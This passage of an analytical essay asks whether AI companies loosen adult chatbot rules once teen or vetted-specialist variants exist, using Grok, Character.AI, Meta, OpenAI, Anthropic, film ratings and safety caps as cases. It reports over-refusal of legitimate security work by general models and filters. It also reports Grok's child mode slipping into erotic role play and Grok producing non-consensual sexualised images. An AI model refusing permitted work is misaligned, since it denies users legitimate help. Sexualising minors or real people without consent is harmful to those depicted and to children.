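On paper that is a substantial restricted variant, stricter in some ways than ChatGPT for Teens, but it failed in both ways relevant to the simple model. A teenager who gave an adult birth date in the app got full access, and Grok didn't use clues in the conversation, such as talk of high school, to correct the age. The website never asked for an age. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices and taking part in erotic role play. The image tool also produced sexualised pictures with Kids Mode on.

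Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes Grok as having "no content filters for young people", which is only a slight exaggeration for the app Common Sense Media tested.

On the website, where the age gate caught nobody, the best default in the simple model stays at 0.24, the same as for a product with no teen version. For the app, if half of minors lie about their age and half of the general version's permissiveness carries over into the children's mode, the best default is about 0.30, compared with 0.50 under perfect separation. A children's mode this weak could justify very little extra freedom for adults, and certainly not access to Ani.

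It is less clear whether the children's mode helped Grok keep its low rating. The mode didn't count under Apple's rules, so formally the rating depended on how often xAI said sexual content appeared. The change from 12+ to 13+ needn't reflect a new judgement by anyone, because Apple was converting existing ratings from old answers. An executive might sincerely have thought 13+ was fair because a 13-year-old who gave their real age would get only story time and Good Rudi. But a parent who reads the rating as a description of the app would be badly misled.

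Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review*, a guide for parents, gives Apple's rating as 16+ and Google's as Teen, presumably after the rating rose. A copy of Grok's App Store page from 23 November 2026 describes sexual content, realistic violence and medical information as infrequent. Each of those answers leads to 13+ in Apple's table, so Grok would be rated 16+ only if another answer raised the rating or the developer chose a higher one. A customer review on the App Store page calls Ani "super spicy" and warns that she is for adults.

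The page did not yet list Dating and Relationships among the app's contents. If Ani is still in the app in January, Apple's new rule should raise the app's rating to 18+, regardless of how the children's mode works.

### What changed after the image scandal

In December 2025, many users discovered that they could ask Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, to undress people in photographs. Common Sense Media cites a Bloomberg report that the account was generating nearly 6,700 sexualised images an hour by early January.

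xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying users. As Sherwood News noted, it left the separate app and website largely untouched, and Grok meanwhile climbed from 44th to fourth place in Apple's app rankings. On 15 January xAI restricted the Grok account's ability to edit pictures of real people, although Common Sense Media could still get revealing deepfakes from a free account.

Apple told three US senators in a letter that it had privately rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and warned xAI that it might remove Grok, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple accepted a second version. In April, NBC News found far fewer sexualized images on X but could still get Grok to make similar ones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Later in the year, Apple updated its guidelines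 to require apps to prevent and remove sexual images made without consent, including those made with AI.

xAI thus tightened Grok's general version, and the pressure came from governments, the press and Apple. The children's mode had nothing to do with it. Age separation could not have excused the images either, since the person harmed is the one in the picture. Common Sense Media reports that X and xAI blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking", which would be the same excuse whether or not Grok had a version for children.

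The threat to remove the app was also a much stronger measure than any age rating. An 18+ rating would have kept some teenagers from using the tool, but it would not have protected people whose photographs were uploaded by adults.

### Age checks by the stores

Grok's age gate failed mainly because it accepted whatever birth date users entered, and an app store that has verified a user's age could supply a more reliable one. A Texas law now requires app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Apple began applying the law to new accounts in the state on 4 June 2026. ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reported that the US Supreme Court declined in July to block the law while the litigation continues. Utah and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025.

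The Texas law could reduce the share of minors an app fails to identify, because developers can ask Apple for the age category of any account the law covers. That would strengthen the case for a less restricted adult version in Texas. The law doesn't help identify minors on Grok's website, which a teenager can open without going through an app store.

### Character.AI separates and then excludes minors

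Character.AI let people chat with characters that other users had created. It is a better test than Grok of whether a company loosens the general version of a product to compensate for a restricted one, because its restricted version has a clear starting date. In December 2024, facing lawsuits over harm to young users, the company announced a separate model for under-18s with tighter limits on romantic and sexual material, while adults kept the existing model. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. It also added new age checks.

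A relaxation for adults would be easiest to defend after that second step. Once minors can't have open-ended chats at all, only those who get past the age check can use the general version, and the rest have no teen model that could expose them to adult behaviour through weak restrictions. In the simple model, *k* is then zero, and the best default for adults depends only on how many minors get past the age check and how much the content harms adults.

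Before then, in the summer of 2025, Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNN that he wanted the company's filters to be less overbearing because they too often blocked harmless material, such as mentions of blood in vampire stories. He said this about seven months after the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, so the timing is consistent with loosening the general version because teenagers had a restricted one. The reason he gave doesn't fit that explanation, since blocking a harmless vampire story is a mistake whatever the user's age.

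To show that Character.AI relaxed its adult filters after November 2025, someone would need dated copies of its rules, or results from the same prompts run on adult accounts before and after the ban. An executive's wish is not evidence that the filters changed. Complaints and praise from users are weak evidence, because the company changed its models often and a new model can feel freer even if the filter hasn't changed. The ban itself shows only that Character.AI became much stricter with minors.

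### Meta's PG-13 label and its chatbot rules

In October 2025 Meta announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would by default show roughly what they might see in a PG-13 film, and that its AI would follow the same standard when talking to them. The Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film ratings, objected that Meta had not consulted it and did not have permission to use the label, and sent a letter demanding that Meta stop. A panel of parents rates each film after watching the finished version, but nobody can review a chatbot's conversations in advance, so Meta could not do the kind of checking that the label implies.

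The label also followed a scandal over Meta's chatbot rules. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The first change for minors therefore corrected a rule that should never have existed. In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version for them.

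Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico give a rare view of how Meta weighed teenage users against adults. In January 2026, Reuters reported on messages and meeting notes from early 2024 in which staff described the views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. By these accounts, he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers at least, but also wanted looser rules than the staff had proposed, with racier talk allowed for adults. Meta replied that the state had chosen the documents selectively. They are second-hand summaries put forward by one side, so they are better evidence of what Meta discussed than of what any one person intended.

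If the summaries are accurate, Meta was considering both strict rules for some minors and freer rules for adults more than a year before it adopted the PG-13 label. Altman's letter of September 2025 also set out both aims together. The label can't have caused Meta's earlier preference for freer adult rules, but a plan to treat the two groups differently may have made those rules easier to accept inside the company.

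Meta's best-known loosening of its safety rules concerned users' posts, not chatbots. It introduced restricted Instagram accounts for teenagers in September 2024 and loosened its rules on hateful speech for everyone four months later. Meta justified the change by citing free expression and its moderators' mistakes, not the teen accounts. Those accounts would have been a strange justification, because the looser rules also covered what teenagers could post.

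### Order and justification

The clearest sign that a restricted version leads a company to loosen its general version would be a company that built the restricted version, then relaxed the general version's safety rules and gave the restricted version as its reason. None of these cases clearly fits that pattern.

| Case | Did a restricted variant come first? | Did the company cite it when relaxing the general version? |
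|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's adult mode | No. OpenAI was considering adult content before it had a teen version | Yes, it cited age-gating, but it never released the feature |
| Grok's companions | A children's mode existed when Ani arrived, but it worked badly | xAI's reported excuses for the later image scandal did not mention it |
| Character.AI's filters | Yes, in December 2024 | Anand spoke of harmless content being blocked |
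| Meta's chatbot rules | No. Meta discussed rules for adults and teenagers together in 2024 | The 2024 discussions came before the PG-13 label |

The tests can miss real cases, because a company has little reason to cite its teen version if that would draw attention to a looser adult one, and it can plan both before releasing either. The tests can also count false cases, when the reason a company gives is a pretext. Character.AI comes closest on timing and OpenAI on justification, but a stated wish and a shelved feature are weak evidence of a general pattern.

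Grok is the most permissive of the four and had the least convincing children's mode. If strong restricted versions allowed companies to loosen their general ones, we would expect the most permissive product to have the most convincing children's mode. xAI marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and it evidently didn't need to protect children well before offering adults Ani.

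## Different rules for businesses, consumers and vetted users

AI companies also set different rules for businesses and consumers, and they give approved specialists more freedom than anyone else. Moving teenagers out of the general version removes a reason to keep it strict, but moving specialists out should reduce the pressure to loosen it, because they had good reasons to want looser rules.

### The app and the API

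OpenAI runs ChatGPT and also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to a model and get a reply. A pupil using a homework app may therefore be talking to an OpenAI model without ever having opened ChatGPT.

A model will tend to refuse what OpenAI has trained it to refuse, both in OpenAI's own apps and through the API. A filter works only where the company installs it. OpenAI screens cybersecurity requests on both, but its age prediction relies on signals from a ChatGPT account, which the pupil with the homework app may not have.

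The remaining safeguard is the contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to let minors use the services without a parent's consent, or to send OpenAI personal information about children under 13. The contract can't stop a bad reply, but if OpenAI discovers a breach, it has grounds to cut the customer off.

Where a company loosens a limit determines who is affected. Relaxing a filter that exists only in ChatGPT doesn't affect OpenAI's API customers. But if OpenAI relaxes the model's training because ChatGPT's teen settings will protect teenagers, every business that buys the same model gets the looser behaviour without those settings. A developer who used OpenAI's spring 2026 models without ChatGPT's filter for graphic erotica would have had to handle their looser behaviour themselves.

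The simple model can include this. If one minor in five (an invented figure) uses OpenAI's model only through other companies' apps, none of which pass on the user's age, and ChatGPT's own gate misses 12% of the rest, then about 30% of minors get the adult behaviour. The best adult default then falls from 0.44 to 0.38, but only for limits that OpenAI relaxes in the AI model itself.

A business can narrow this gap considerably by telling the model that it is talking to a child, which greatly improved the replies in the KIDBench tests. But the business has to know who its users are and take the trouble to tell the model.

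### What the two policies require of businesses

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to all its products. The company merged its rules for different products into a single set in October 2025. Altman promised adults more freedom than teenagers that same month, so the company was also planning rules that differed by age. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has separate terms of service for individuals and businesses, but its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, covers both.

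| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica for adults | Not on the list of banned uses | Banned for all users |
| Products that minors use | No graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content; no sexual or violent role play; no promotion of unhealthy dieting, dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods | Extra guidelines in a support article, plus applicable law |
| Personal advice in fields such as law and medicine | If the advice requires a licence, a licensed professional must be appropriately involved | A qualified person must review it first, and must hold a licence where the law requires one |
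| Decisions about people's jobs, credit, housing or insurance | No automation without human review | Human review, with an exception for some favourable decisions; the person must learn that AI was involved |
| Chatbots that talk to the public | May not claim professional credentials | Must disclose that they are AI |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Contracts with some governments; verification programmes for security and life sciences |

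Neither policy gives businesses an option to enable erotica. Anthropic bans it, including "erotic chats". OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything sexual involving minors, but its usage policies don't mention consensual erotica for adults. OpenAI instead restricts it through the Model Spec's rule and the training based on that rule. OpenAI could therefore let businesses offer erotica without changing these policies, whereas Anthropic would have to rewrite a published ban that every customer has agreed to.

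Businesses can change many other things, because developers may override the Model Spec's defaults. A business needs OpenAI's permission for uses that the policies forbid, and that permission covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

OpenAI used to check far more in advance. According to its changelog, until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval of their applications, and in November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register at all. It said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring "instead". This loosened the rules for businesses, and OpenAI explained the change by pointing to monitoring rather than to a stricter version for other users.

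OpenAI's policies include many of the same protections for minors as ChatGPT for Teens, but not its limits on romantic language or claims to have feelings. A companion app built on the API could apparently let its character tell a 15-year-old that it had missed them, unless OpenAI judged that this endangered the child. The policies also don't specify how a business should find out which of its users are minors. Teenagers who leave ChatGPT for an app built on the same model may therefore lose some protection, even if the app's owner follows all of the policies.

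### Anthropic's exemption for business use

For about fourteen months, Anthropic's rule on high-risk uses was openly stricter for consumers than for businesses. The rule requires extra safeguards for uses such as legal, financial and employment advice, chiefly review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. In its *Usage policy update* (August 2025), Anthropic wrote that these requirements applied when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Its stated reason was that Claude's use had "expanded across enterprise use cases".

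The summary at the top of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied the requirements to "specific use cases that pose an elevated risk of harm" and did not limit them to consumers. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but a business that had read the older summary literally could reasonably have seen it as a relaxation.

Businesses and consumers face different risks, which is a better argument for exempting businesses from a rule than the growth of enterprise use. A company lawyer who asks Claude to summarise a supply contract can check the summary and is responsible for the result, while a tenant who asks whether a landlord can evict them may have nobody else to ask. The growth of enterprise use is a reason to say how a rule applies to businesses, but hardly a reason to exempt them. Anthropic did not argue that strict consumer rules made looser business rules safe.

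That argument works for the supply contract but not for every deal between businesses, because an exemption based on who reads the output doesn't protect everyone the output can hurt. Suppose a software firm uses Claude to rank job applicants and sells the rankings to an employer. Both parties are businesses, but an applicant who never sees the rankings may be turned down because of a mistake in them.

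Anthropic's current policy applies its requirements to "anyone" who uses its products for a high-risk recommendation, including screening and ranking job candidates. It exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, so a supply contract is normally still exempt, while job applicants are now clearly protected. The main requirement that still applies only to consumer-facing products is that chatbots disclose that they are AI, which matters less for staff using a tool their employer gave them.

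Accounts differ on how much this changed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as clarification. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays the company's position that the high-risk duties have not changed, but warns developers that customers and lawyers can now hold them to the explicit wording. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) found some rules wider and others narrower. For example, automatically generated content for publication no longer requires human review and disclosure as a high-risk use. Insurers may now also pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law permits.

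If the 2026 text only clarified the rule, the 2025 exemption never covered the applicant and there was little loosening to explain. If the exemption did cover such cases, Anthropic withdrew it while keeping the consumer protections, which is odd if it had used those protections to justify the exemption. Differences in risk explain most of the 2025 wording, and a wish to make compliance easier for business customers may explain some of the rest. There is no sign that the stricter consumer rule caused the looser business one.

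Anthropic has also relaxed rules for everyone at once. In 2025 it narrowed its ban on lobbying and campaign content after users complained that the ban hindered policy research and civic education. Rijo reports that in 2026 it dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Neither change depended on moving a protected group to a stricter version. Companies revise their rules often, so some rules will loosen soon after a restricted version launches, whether or not that version had any influence.

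### Vetted access for security specialists

In cybersecurity, companies have separated some users from the general audience to give them more freedom. The same request may come from someone testing their employer's systems or from a criminal, and the model usually can't tell which. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

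That month OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to do security work and to refuse fewer requests for it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests in an internal test of advanced security work.

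| Version | Who could use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | General users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users | 95.0% |

In the table, removing the filters raised completion by only half a percentage point, while retraining the model raised it by 93 points. For these requests, nearly all of the general version's caution came from the model's training. Blue can still be useful, because OpenAI chose test requests near the limit of what it allows anyone to do, and it says its filters also block legitimate defensive work that the model itself would do.

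OpenAI controls access with identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed hardware security keys. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, while Red is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. On its help page, OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak access to a customer's internal work and says that no purchase or contract guarantees approval. A separate partner programme lets some security companies build the models into what they sell.

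Even a vetted specialist gets the standard refusals until Daybreak is turned on. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user also has to switch it on.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a similar one for life sciences. Its written rule already lets any user do security research on systems they own or have permission to test, but its real-time filters may block some of that work. Users who need to do the blocked work can apply for "adjusted safeguards", subject to each programme's eligibility criteria. Anthropic therefore describes a programme that loosens the filters without changing the written rule, whereas OpenAI's Red tier also changes the model's training.

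Anthropic now states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, so it accepts that its filters are stricter than its rules. Blocking permitted work would be harder to defend if specialists had no other way to do it.

### Does vetted access keep the general version strict?

A variation on the simple model shows why it might. Let *v* be the share of users who are legitimate specialists, *B* the benefit each of them gets from permissiveness, and *b* the much smaller benefit to everyone else. Let *H* be the harm to the public, averaged over all users, and assume that the specialists cause none of it. If everyone shares one version, the best default is

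s = (v·B + (1−v)·b) / H

With invented values of v = 0.02, B = 10, b = 0.1 and H = 1, this gives 0.30. Specialists are only 2% of users, but they account for about two thirds of the benefit. If they all move to a vetted variant, the term v·B drops out, but H stays the same because the would-be criminals still use the general version. The best general default then falls to 0.10.

If vetting leaves out half of the specialists, the best general default is 0.20, because those people still depend on the general version. Independent researchers face this problem. OpenAI's access table from late November shows that Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue. Getting fewer refusals from them requires Red, which individuals can't apply for. A lone researcher with Blue approval therefore gets the same refusals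 from those two models as the general public.

There is less evidence that vetted access made general versions stricter. The 1.5% figure shows that one general model was very strict in August, but OpenAI did not publish a result for an earlier general model on the same test, so it is unclear whether the general version had been looser before. By this measure, it could hardly have become much stricter afterwards.

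OpenAI's system cards offer an indirect comparison. In the August card, the failure rate on non-violent illicit behaviour fell from 4.3% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The theory predicts a fall, but this category includes crimes such as fraud, for which OpenAI has no comparable vetted tier. If the general models became stricter there too, better safety training is a simpler explanation than specialists leaving.

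Growing capability is another possible common cause. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed its forthcoming model, Astra, days before the August announcement, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. A company with such a model has reason to tighten the general version and to give defenders a head start, even if neither measure affects the other. OpenAI's stricter access rules for its newest models fit this explanation well.

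OpenAI's response to complaints is better evidence for the theory. Security researchers told the company that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too much. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, while the general model went on refusing nearly everything in the same test. Without a vetted tier, the company would have had to disappoint those researchers or relax a model that anyone could use. It might well have chosen to disappoint them, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI would have loosened the general version. It does show that the vetted tier let OpenAI address the complaints without doing so.

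If approved users of a vetted variant caused few problems, a company might also decide over time that the general version's restrictions were excessive and relax them for everyone. This has not happened so far with the Daybreak tiers. The general version kept its standard safeguards on every listed model, and OpenAI required more vetting for the newer ones.

The best default for the general version therefore depends on which users leave it. When teenagers move to a separate version, the best default for sexual content becomes more permissive, and when specialists move, the best default for security answers becomes stricter. A company that moves both groups may have good reason to loosen its rules on sexual content while tightening those on security answers.

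A company can choose which group of users to move out of the general version. OpenAI, for example, could move teenagers to a separate version and offer erotica in the general one, or it could offer erotica only in a separate tier for adults who prove their age. Under the first arrangement, a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult could get erotica. The second would prevent this, but adults who would rather not show ID would have to do so or go without.

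## Film ratings, safety caps and moral licensing

American film studios made a similar choice in 1968, when they replaced a single set of content rules for all audiences with age-based categories. Researchers now have decades of films to compare. Economists and psychologists have also studied the broader questions of whether safety devices make people careless and whether good deeds make people feel entitled to bad ones.

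### From a single code to age categories

For more than thirty years, Hollywood made films for adults under rules that also had to suit children. *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), the Motion Picture Association of America's own history, recounts how the studios adopted the Production Code, or Hays Code, in 1930. From 1934 they required every film to have a certificate of approval before release, with a $25,000 fine for violations. The Code restricted "lustful" kissing, toilet jokes and sympathy for criminals in films for all audiences.

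Jack Valenti took over the association in 1966 and in 1968 replaced the Code with four ratings: G, M (later renamed PG), R and X. Directors could now film more or less what they liked, but children could not see all of it. In effect, the industry had voluntarily adopted the principle of *Butler v. Michigan*.

Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, coded the violence and sex in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, and found that both became significantly more explicit after ratings began in 1968. But only R-rated films had more explicit sex than films made before then. This is what a separation effect should look like, since adults got freer films while the films open to children stayed much as they had been.

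It is harder to say how much of the change the ratings caused, because the Code was already failing. The Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films in 1952. The association relaxed its rules on prostitution and drug use in 1956, and in 1959 *Some Like It Hot* violated much of the Code and became one of the year's biggest hits. Changing public taste could have produced both the ratings and the freer films.

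Much of the Code also had little to do with children. An early version banned interracial relationships on screen, and the Code's chief enforcer, Joseph Breen, used a clause about offending other countries to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War. Studios didn't need an age category to justify dropping such rules. In the simple model, the old default was stricter than even a mixed audience required, so part of the loosening after 1968 would have been right even if children were still in the audience.

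### Violence in PG-13 films

The association added the PG-13 rating in 1984, after parents complained about a scene in the PG-rated *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* in which a man's beating heart is pulled out. PG-13 "strongly cautions" parents but keeps nobody out, whereas anyone under 17 needs an adult to see an R-rated film. A violent film can therefore sell more tickets to teenagers if it gets a PG-13.

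Critics have long suspected *ratings creep*, a rise over time in the violent, sexual or coarse content allowed within one rating. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health tested this in 2004 by comparing the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content from Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind, two independent services. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that violence had increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. According to Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, Thompson and Yokota concluded that a PG-13 film of 2003 might have been rated R in 1992.

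The study of 1,906 films found less violence and sex in *The Santa Clause* (PG, 1994) than in its G-rated sequel of 2002. The National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* disputes this example because the original has mildly risqué lines and a broken marriage, which could upset many children more than anything in the sequel. One disputed pair hardly overturns the overall trend, but it shows that content scores can miss what a parent would care about. The services' standards may also have changed over eleven years.

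Nalkur and colleagues found ratings creep for violence but not for sex. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Under MPAA's Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010), a press release about their study, adds that PG-13 films from 2001 to 2006 were significantly more violent than R-rated films from 1977 to 1984. Their finding on sex may differ from Thompson and Yokota's because the two teams measured different things. Nalkur and colleagues measured how explicit popular films were, and a film can contain more innuendo without becoming more explicit.

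A category's average can also rise without any film becoming more violent. Suppose three PG-13 films score 1, 2 and 3 for violence and three R-rated films score 4, 5 and 6. If the board starts giving films that score 4 a PG-13, the PG-13 average rises from 2 to 2.5 and the R average from 5 to 5.5. Nalkur and colleagues found that films that would once have received an R were increasingly getting a PG-13. Films were also becoming more violent, so this change in ratings explains only part of the rise.

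The best-known study, *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013), used 945 films from the yearly top 30 between 1950 and 2012. For films released since 1985, coders who did not know a film's year or rating marked each violent five-minute segment in which someone shot a living target. Gun violence declined slightly in G and PG films and showed no trend in R-rated films. In PG-13 films it was zero in 1985 and 1986, matched or exceeded the R level from 2009, and passed the R average in 2012.

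The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Ohio State University's *Gun use in PG-13 movies has more than tripled since 1985* gave the figure that many news reports used, but the researchers' follow-up, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, describes the same finding as "more than doubled". The starting rate was zero, which cannot double or triple, so both figures must depend on a smoothed trend or a later starting point.

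The paper's averages don't fit together well either. It gives 2.15 gun-violence segments an hour for R-rated films and 1.26 for G and PG films. If a typical film runs a little under two hours, those two groups would account for nearly all of the 783 segments the coders found, leaving almost none for the PG-13 films that supposedly caught up. The sample also has only fifteen films a year, so comparing two ratings within a single year means comparing a handful of films. The long-term trend deserves more confidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* reports that the follow-up found it "continues unabated" through 2015.

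### The ratings board's reply

Valenti called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards had not changed. The association says the ratings board's job is to "reflect standards, not set them". The board consists of eight to thirteen parents with no ties to the film industry, who vote for the rating they think most American parents would choose.

Joan Graves, who led the board for many years, told the Associated Press after the gun study that "there is more violence" in films, but argued that much of it came from comic-book films and was neither graphic nor brutal (Coyle, 2013, *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system*). In Stanford Magazine's *Discretion Adviser*, she said that stylised violence was more acceptable than in the 1970s and drug use much less so. That counts against the idea that the board simply gives studios whatever they want, since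 studios would presumably have liked leniency on drugs too.

In the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), a survey of 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16, 83% agreed that the ratings were accurate. But 63% called gun violence inappropriate for a PG-13 film, while 35% said so of action or fantasy violence. Bushman and colleagues counted weapons that fire energy beams as guns, so their figures combine two kinds of violence that parents judge differently. Graves's defence works for a superhero with a ray gun but less well for a realistic shooting.

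The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked parents about this more directly in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*. Parents thought PG-13 films with gun violence suited children 15 and over if the violence seemed justified, and 16 and over if it did not, even when it was bloodless. Both ages are higher than the rating suggests.

The board's reply is also somewhat circular. The association asked parents to judge what belonged in PG-13 films "based on your experience with the PG-13 rating", and parents get that experience from films the board has already rated. If parents come to expect slightly more violence each year, they will approve each small increase when surveyed, even as the increases add up over many years. Among the 220 parents who had seen a film they thought was wrongly rated, 72% gave reasons that implied the rating was too lenient, and 12% gave reasons that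 implied it was too strict.

The rise of explicit sex in R-rated films resembles an AI company giving adults more freedom once teenagers have their own version. The rise of violence in PG-13 films resembles a company slowly relaxing the teen version itself. That is not compensating loosening, but it would still weaken the case for adult freedom, because the teen version that the company cites would protect teenagers less than it once did.

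An AI company has a similar incentive to loosen the rules of a teen version, because teenagers may leave a chatbot that refuses too much. It also faces less resistance than a film studio, because a separate board rates the studio's films, although that board belongs to the studios' trade association. OpenAI writes the rules for ChatGPT, trains the model to follow them and grades the results itself.

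Ratings creep took decades, and researchers can still code the content of a film from 1985. ChatGPT's scores on sexual content fell and recovered within a few months in 2026, which looks more like engineers adjusting a product than a ratings board following public taste.

### Safety caps and the lulling effect

In 1972 the US government began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and certain other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi pointed out that the caps would work only if parents did not become less careful. A parent might leave a cap off because it was hard to open, or leave the bottle within reach, believing a child could not open it.

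Viscusi found no clear drop in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps. He also found more poisonings from painkillers that the rule did not yet cover, and inferred that the caps had made parents less careful with medicines generally. Of the results discussed here, this second one is the closest to the suspicion about chatbots, because protection on one product seemed to make people less careful with another. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), a broader study of American product-safety rules, Viscusi found no "clearcut evidence" that the regulator's actions had made products significantly safer.

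Gregory Rodgers, an economist at that regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, later reached the opposite conclusion about the caps. The agency's *Child-Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that caps on aspirin and oral prescription medicines had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The estimate allows for changes in how much medicine people took and for the general decline in accidental child deaths. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* (2026), a medical review, cites a nearly 45% reduction in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five.

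The two sides measured different outcomes. Viscusi's title refers to ingestions, cases in which a child swallowed the drug, while Rodgers and the Commission counted deaths. A cap can prevent many deaths while preventing few ingestions. The law, as quoted in *Chasing red herrings* (2018), requires packaging that makes it hard for a child under five to open it "or obtain a toxic or harmful amount" within a reasonable time. A cap that takes a toddler several minutes to open gives an adult time to intervene.

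Suppose that without safety caps, 1,000 children get into medicine bottles and 1% of them, or ten, die. Caps make parents less careful, so 1,200 children get into bottles, but most of them swallow less, which halves the risk of death, and six die. Viscusi's claim that parents relaxed and Rodgers's claim that caps saved lives would then both be true.

They also studied different periods and drugs. Viscusi had data from only the first years of the rule, when many people presumably still had old bottles in their cupboards, and the Commission included prescription medicines. Poisonings were already falling for other reasons, so each estimate depends heavily on what its author assumed would have happened without caps. Rodgers worked for the agency whose rule he was assessing, which is a reason to check his assumptions, but the evidence on deaths now seems strong. *Chasing red herrings* cites a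 systematic review that also linked the caps to lower child mortality.

The carelessness Viscusi described is plausible. *Unsafe storage of household medicines*, a study of four-year-olds in Pelotas, Brazil, cites research in which children got at medicines because someone had left the bottle open, closed it badly or moved the contents to another container. But people surely left bottles open before 1972 too, so such cases don't show that caps made them do it more often. It also means little that over half of child poisonings now involve compliant packaging. If most medicines come with safety caps, most poisonings will involve them even if they work very well.

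Parents of a teenager who uses ChatGPT could become less careful in much the same way. A father who has linked his account to his daughter's may stop asking about her chats because he expects an alert if something is wrong. Common Sense Media's tests, in which alerts were rare or absent, suggest that this could be a serious mistake. Inside a company, engineers who know that a filter will catch graphic erotica may work less hard to train the model not to write it. OpenAI relied on filters between December 2025 and May 2026, which is consistent with that, although it then made the model itself much stricter.

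But a company has more to gain from relaxing its rules than a parent does, and it bears less of the harm. A parent who leaves the cap off saves a few seconds and risks their own child. A company that relaxes its adult rules may gain users and revenue, and most of the harm falls on other people. The company also decides once for millions of users, whereas parents decide separately and many stay careful. The finding that caps saved lives despite some carelessness is therefore only mildly reassuring about AI companies.

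### Moral licensing in individuals

Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for the idea that a good act makes people feel entitled to a worse one. In an experiment published in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked participants to choose among job applicants. For some participants, the strongest applicant was a woman or a Black man, so choosing the best applicant also let them show they were not prejudiced. Those participants were then more willing to say that a different job would suit a man, or a white person, better.

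Irene Blanken and colleagues combined the studies on moral licensing in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggested that researchers or journals had been holding back weak results. In 2019 Kuper and Bott corrected for this with two methods. The first, a selection model, estimates how much less likely weak results are to be published and gives them more weight accordingly. The second, PET-PEESE, uses the way the effect shrinks as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

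The table uses the estimates collected in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a newer meta-analysis. The last column converts each estimate into the chance that a random person who has just done something good behaves worse than a random person who has not, assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width. A chance of 50% means no effect.

| Estimate | Effect size | Chance of behaving worse |
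|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, selection model | 0.18 | 55% |
| Kuper and Bott, PET-PEESE | −0.05 | 49% |
| A later meta-analysis | 0.11 | 53% |

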